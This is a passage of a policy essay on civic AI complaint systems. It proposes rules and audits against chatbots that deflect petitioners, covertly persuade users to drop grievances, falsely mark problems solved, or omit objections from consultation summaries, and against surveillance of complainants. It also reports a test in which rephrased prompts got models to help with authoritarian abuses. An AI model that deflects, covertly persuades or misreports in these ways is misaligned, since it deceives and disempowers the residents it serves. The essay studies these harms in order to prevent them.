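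Sometimes the best advice is to use an official channel. England's Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about councils, offers an AI assistant to people who want to complain. Carey reports that the ombudsman promises a real person will still make every decision. If a council has lost a parent's application for school transport, a chatbot that sends the parent to the ombudsman is helping. But the ombudsman looks for faults in how a council handled a matter, and can't overturn a properly made decision just because residents dislike it. A chatbot that sent the factory's neighbours there without mentioning this limit, or any other option, would be deflecting them.

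The rule also allows honest warnings. If police arrest people at unauthorised marches, the user needs to know that before choosing a date.

### Persuading people to give up

A civic AI system must not try to persuade a user to accept a decision or drop a grievance unless it tells the user that it is doing so and on whose behalf.

AI systems have already out-argued champion debaters, and people can lose a remedy just by waiting. In England, the usual time limit for challenging a council in court is three months. If a chatbot persuaded a resident to wait longer than that, the resident would lose the chance to sue, even if everything the chatbot wrote was true.

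To find out whether a chatbot absorbs dissent, auditors should start by reading its instructions. An instruction such as "reassure residents that the decision was fair" would settle the question if it was hidden from residents. If auditors can't see the instructions, researchers could randomly assign people with real grievances to the chatbot or to a plain web page with the same facts. A few months later, they could ask who had appealed, joined a campaign or given up. If more of the chatbot's users than the web page's readers had given up, without getting more remedies, the chatbot would be absorbing their dissent.

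A council should not be allowed to use a chatbot that looks like a neutral helper but has instructions to win people over to the council's decisions. Users would probably discount the chatbot's advice if they knew about those instructions. The council can still make its case openly. If it truthfully explains why it approved a road, it will win over some opponents, and it would be absurd to ban that.

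Some users need calming, and when a caller threatens to jump off a roof, keeping the caller alive comes before any disclosure. To check whether distress changes how a complaint is handled, auditors could submit the same complaint twice, once in an ordinary tone and once in a distressed one. The distressed user should get more kindness, and perhaps the number of a crisis line, but also the same ticket, appeal deadline and list of options.

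### Using complaints to watch people

Nobody may use complaint data to predict who will protest. Nobody may pass this data to the police or security services unless the complainant asks them to, a specific legal duty requires it, or someone's life is in immediate danger. Complainants must be told about these exceptions before they give their details.

Of the seven rules, this one has the clearest precedents. LEAG's *Secure Reporting* (2026), a briefing from a British group working on labour exploitation, describes a "firewall" between public services and immigration enforcement. Authorities would not share the personal data of people who report a crime unless the law clearly required it, and would explain any such requirement at the outset. The ban on prediction also has support. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *UN Special Rapporteur Report* summarises an April 2026 report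 to the UN on freedom of assembly and association. That report recommends strict prohibitions on predictive policing and social scoring.

People who fear that a complaint will reach the wrong office may not complain. In England and Wales, the Domestic Abuse Commissioner (2023) reported that police had shared the data of 537 victims with Immigration Enforcement over three years. The commissioner argued that sharing one victim's data is enough to deter others.

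China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes a patent from a law university in Chongqing for a system that monitors petitioners. Cameras and noise sensors in the rooms where they meet officials would alert the police to heightened emotion. The system would also rate people as high risk if they were homeless, had gone more than a year without steady work or had stayed indoors for a week. A petitioner who had lost their home and job to a demolition would be rated high risk because of the grievance they had come to report. It is unclear whether anyone has deployed the system.

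Governments defend this kind of data use as a way to save lives. After a driver killed people in Zhuhai in November 2024, a senior Communist Party official called for mining "political and legal data" to find hidden dangers, according to Radio Free Asia's *China plans big data warning system to prevent public killings* (2024). The immigration news service EIN reported that Britain's Home Office has argued that sharing data with the police protects vulnerable victims, and that ending it would harm them. The police inspectorate and two partner bodies had studied the practice and found it was harming the public interest. They recommended "safe reporting pathways" for victims, according to EIN.

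The exception for immediate danger covers a caller who announces a plan to drive into a crowd. Staff can act on that call without giving a risk score to everyone else who complains. Scoring everyone would mostly produce false alarms, since mass killers are even rarer than protest organisers.

A total ban on police contact would be too strict because many callers to Nanjing's hotline want the police, so there is an exception for people who ask. The exception for legal duties is more dangerous because a government can create such duties at any time, as China did for callers who maliciously disrupt hotlines. The ban on predicting who will protest has no exceptions, because one like that could make it ineffective.

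### Leaving out people who reject the plan

A summary of public responses must include objections to the plan itself, and how many people made them, even if the consultation was only about how to carry out the plan.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has described the danger but has not proposed this rule. Its *Mapping the risks and challenges of using AI for citizen participation* warns that AI facilitators may silence minority views, and that AI-written consensus statements may offer "central options" that miss the complexity of the debate. A summary of a consultation about a road's route, for example, could easily leave out the people who reject the road. Comparing the summary with the original responses would reveal the omission.

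An AI system that summarises public comments for a council should not omit objections that officials might consider off topic. Even an objection from one person, such as a man who wants to abolish the council, would take only a line of text. If the summary gives the number of people who made each objection, councillors can distinguish one made by 240 people from one made by a single person.

Fake campaigns are a better reason for caution. The OECD also warns of astroturfing, which means flooding a consultation with misleading contributions to make a position look popular. AI makes this easier, but it also helps real people write to public bodies. *ICO publishes guidance to help public bodies handle AI-generated FOI requests* (Markson, 2026) reports that British authorities are receiving more information requests written with AI tools, and that some of these requests misquote the law. The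 regulator responded with guidance on handling them.

A council can check whether the senders exist by contacting a random sample of them. If it contacts 100 and all of them confirm, it can be about 95 per cent confident that less than 3 per cent of the letters are fake. If 3 per cent were fake, the chance of drawing 100 genuine ones would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. A sender who doesn't reply isn't necessarily fake, since many people ignore emails from the council.

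### Burying posts in secret

A platform must not lower the reach of lawful posts because they oppose those in power or invite people to organise, unless it has published that policy and tells the author. It must never do so on a government's behalf.

In 2019 a United Nations report described Facebook, Twitter and YouTube as gatekeepers to people's rights of assembly and association. Secret penalties would let such platforms keep people from exercising those rights without their knowledge. European law already requires some disclosure of penalties.

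Outside audits can easily miss a penalty that halves a group's reach. A regulator could get much clearer evidence by making the platform run an experiment. The platform would remove any penalty from a random half of the posts that its software labels as invitations to protest, then compare how many people saw each half. The regulator would also need to check that the platform had disclosed all of its labels.

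Platforms can act against spammers and fake campaigns by penalising conduct, such as one operator running 500 accounts, without considering the cause the accounts promote. The same penalty would then apply to commentators whom a government pays to pose as ordinary users. Platforms will say that explaining penalties helps spammers and fake campaigns avoid them, but a platform could delay its notice while it investigates.

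The rule protects only lawful dissent, so it doesn't cover a post that tells people to bring petrol bombs. If someone replies to an invitation to a peaceful march by threatening the mayor, the platform can remove the threat and leave the invitation.

### Would disclosure or a human be enough?

Disclosure works when people can act on the information. A user who learns that the town's chatbot won't help with petitions can quickly switch to another chatbot. Disclosure works badly for police data. Instead of a firewall between the police and immigration enforcement, the Home Office offered a protocol that would tell migrant victims more about how it would share their data. A victim who learned that a call to the police might reach immigration enforcement might well hang up. So it makes sense to ban outright some behaviours that no honest complaint office needs, such as predicting who will protest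 or calling an unsolved problem solved.

Most existing recommendations are broader. The OECD's *What can governments do?* advises governments to be open about their use of AI in consultations, create ways to seek redress and keep in-person or low-tech alternatives. It also recommends against replacing consultation with AI predictions. This is good advice, but a town could follow nearly all of it and still run a chatbot that deflects petitioners.

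Some complaint bodies promise access to a person. Under the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *AI ethics & transparency policy* (2026), people who complain to this British body can find out when it used AI and how closely humans oversaw it. They can also ask a human to review any decision that AI made alone. The right to human review wouldn't help someone whom a chatbot has deflected, because the chatbot hasn't decided anything. It also wouldn't help if a clerk approved whatever the software proposed.

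Reaching a human isn't enough. Lakeville's callers reached one straight away, but that person had no power over the factory. A more useful right would be to reach someone who can change the decision, or at least to learn who that is and how to contact them.

### What an audit could do

An auditor could send a chatbot pairs of complaints that match in facts and politeness except for one difference. In one complaint, the user's heating has failed. In the other, the heating has failed throughout the building and the user wants to act with the neighbours. The table shows invented results for 200 pairs.

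| Response | Individual complaint | Collective complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Useful help | 180 | 120 |
| Deflection | 14 | 70 |
| Refusal | 6 | 10 |

The chatbot failed to help 10 per cent of the individual users and 40 per cent of the collective ones, a gap far too large to be chance. If the auditor counted only refusals, the rates would be 3 and 5 per cent, and a difference that small could be chance.

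An audit needs reviewers to decide what counts as a deflection. Liu and colleagues used AI reviewers, whose verdicts closely matched those of human coders on 480 answers. Auditors should also vary the wording of their questions. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues asked models to help with authoritarian abuses and had software rephrase the requests they refused. The Chinese-developed models eventually complied with 74.5 per cent of the requests they had first refused in English. Residents won't rephrase their questions that persistently, so an audit should use wording that residents actually use.

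Fake complaints waste officials' time, and many portals require an identity number, so an auditor could recruit volunteers with real grievances instead. For example, the auditor could find many buildings that have lost their heating and randomly choose in which ones the tenants mention their neighbours when they complain and in which they mention only their own flat. The auditor would need to randomise whole buildings rather than tenants, because one tenant's complaint could get the heating fixed for everyone in the building. The auditor could then follow the complaints until somebody repaired the heating or refused to, which isn't possible with invented complaints.

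Published resolution rates would be useful if they covered every complaint. An office should report how many complaints it received, remedied, refused, left open and excluded from its statistics, with separate figures for shared grievances. Otherwise it can raise its resolution rate by excluding the hardest cases. In Lok Sabha's *Efficacy of Grievance Redressal by CPGRAMS* (2025), a member of India's parliament asks the government about "procedural closures" on the national portal and about independent audits of how well it resolves complaints. Other legislatures could ask the same questions.

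Someone who has read the original documents needs to check AI summaries of them. *Fault Lines* (2026), an interview study of AI in Britain's public sector, describes a social worker who used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment. Copilot produced a summary with a completely different meaning, and a client might have received the wrong care if the social worker hadn't noticed.

For a consultation with 1,000 responses, an auditor could read 100 at random and check whether the summary includes each of their main points. If 40 people made an objection, there is only about a 1.5 per cent chance that the sample includes none of them. If four people made it, the chance is about 66 per cent. To find rare objections, the auditor would have to search all the responses, perhaps with a different model from the one that wrote the summary.

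An auditor can also compare the plan before and after the consultation. *Lost in Translation* (2025) describes how Colombia's government said that citizens' feedback had improved its AI roadmap. The government published the final version six days after the consultation closed, with the same structure and content as the original draft. Officials might have found little worth changing, but the document didn't identify any changes that came from the public.

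Audits matter more if officials decide beforehand what results would make them shut a system down. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six government and police AI systems in six countries. Officials had formally dismantled only one, an Amsterdam system for checking welfare applications, after a series of bias audits. They could cite test results showing that it did worse than the method it was meant to replace. Sania and colleagues recommend setting clear criteria for stopping before a pilot begins, so that officials can more easily back out without losing face. For a complaint chatbot, a council could promise to switch it off if it deflected collective complaints much more often than individual ones.

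### Who enforces the rules against the state?

A government that runs a chatbot usually also funds the regulator and writes the rules. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) examines a North Carolina framework that requires agencies to notify people whom their AI may affect. By its own terms, the framework creates no right enforceable against the state, so a resident who never gets the notice can't sue under it. Among the government instruments it examined, the study found none in force that gave people a specific right to challenge or correct a state decision made with AI. They would have to rely on ordinary appeals and lawsuits.

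The simplest improvement would be to give complainants that right, but they would also need evidence. Romero (2026), the UN special rapporteur whose report recommended banning predictive policing, argues in *The Quiet Erosion of Collective Action Under Digital Surveillance* that secrecy about governments' dealings with private companies makes surveillance extremely hard to challenge in court. Complaint systems would raise the same problem, so a court or ombudsman would need to see the chatbot's instructions, the groups into which the software sorted complaints, and a log of who had received the data.

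Ombudsmen are a promising choice because they already investigate public bodies, but they may not be ready. In its *AI Strategy*, England's Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman aims "to get to a position" where it can hold councils to account for the AI they use to reach decisions. Even that aim might not cover a chatbot that deflects people, or a summary that leaves them out, if the council said that neither had made a decision.

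None of this helps much where the courts and ombudsmen answer to the ruler, but outside monitors can still publish what they find. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) collects evidence of governments using AI in ways that pose unacceptable risks, including biometric surveillance, influence operations and discriminatory public services. It has no category for complaint systems that keep complainants apart from one another, and adding one would give researchers a reason to look for them.

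International courts can rule against a state but may be unable to make it comply. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe how Moscow's metro surveillance system identified Nikolay Glukhin after he held a solo demonstration in 2019. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in his favour in 2023, after Russia had stopped recognising its authority. The judgment still set a precedent for countries that recognise the court.

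### What a developer can do

An AI company can train its model to follow the rules about conversations. The model can say so when it won't help with a petition, and it can avoid posing as neutral while arguing for the council or calling a complaint resolved without evidence. It can also include objections to a plan in any summary of public responses, even if the official asked only about the plan's details.

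The other rules depend on what customers do outside the conversation, so they belong in contracts. A developer could forbid governments from using its models to predict who will protest, and require them to allow independent audits. It could also reserve the right to suspend the service after a breach. Sania and colleagues warn that users can ignore or bypass such conditions, and recommend building safeguards into the system itself. For example, a complaint tool could be built without a way to export names to the police, and could delete personal details after a fixed period.

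Developers can't always control how their models are used. China Media Project describes a proposal from Guizhou Normal University to use OpenAI's models as the "core reasoning tool" for predicting social incidents from people's personalities and emotions. OpenAI bars individual users in China, but businesses there can still reach its models through Microsoft. OpenAI could ask Microsoft to cut off a customer who used them this way. A company in Shenzhen has proposed using one of Meta's Llama models, which anyone can download, to monitor social media for negative sentiment. Meta couldn't switch off a downloaded copy, and whoever had it could retrain it to remove any behaviour they disliked.
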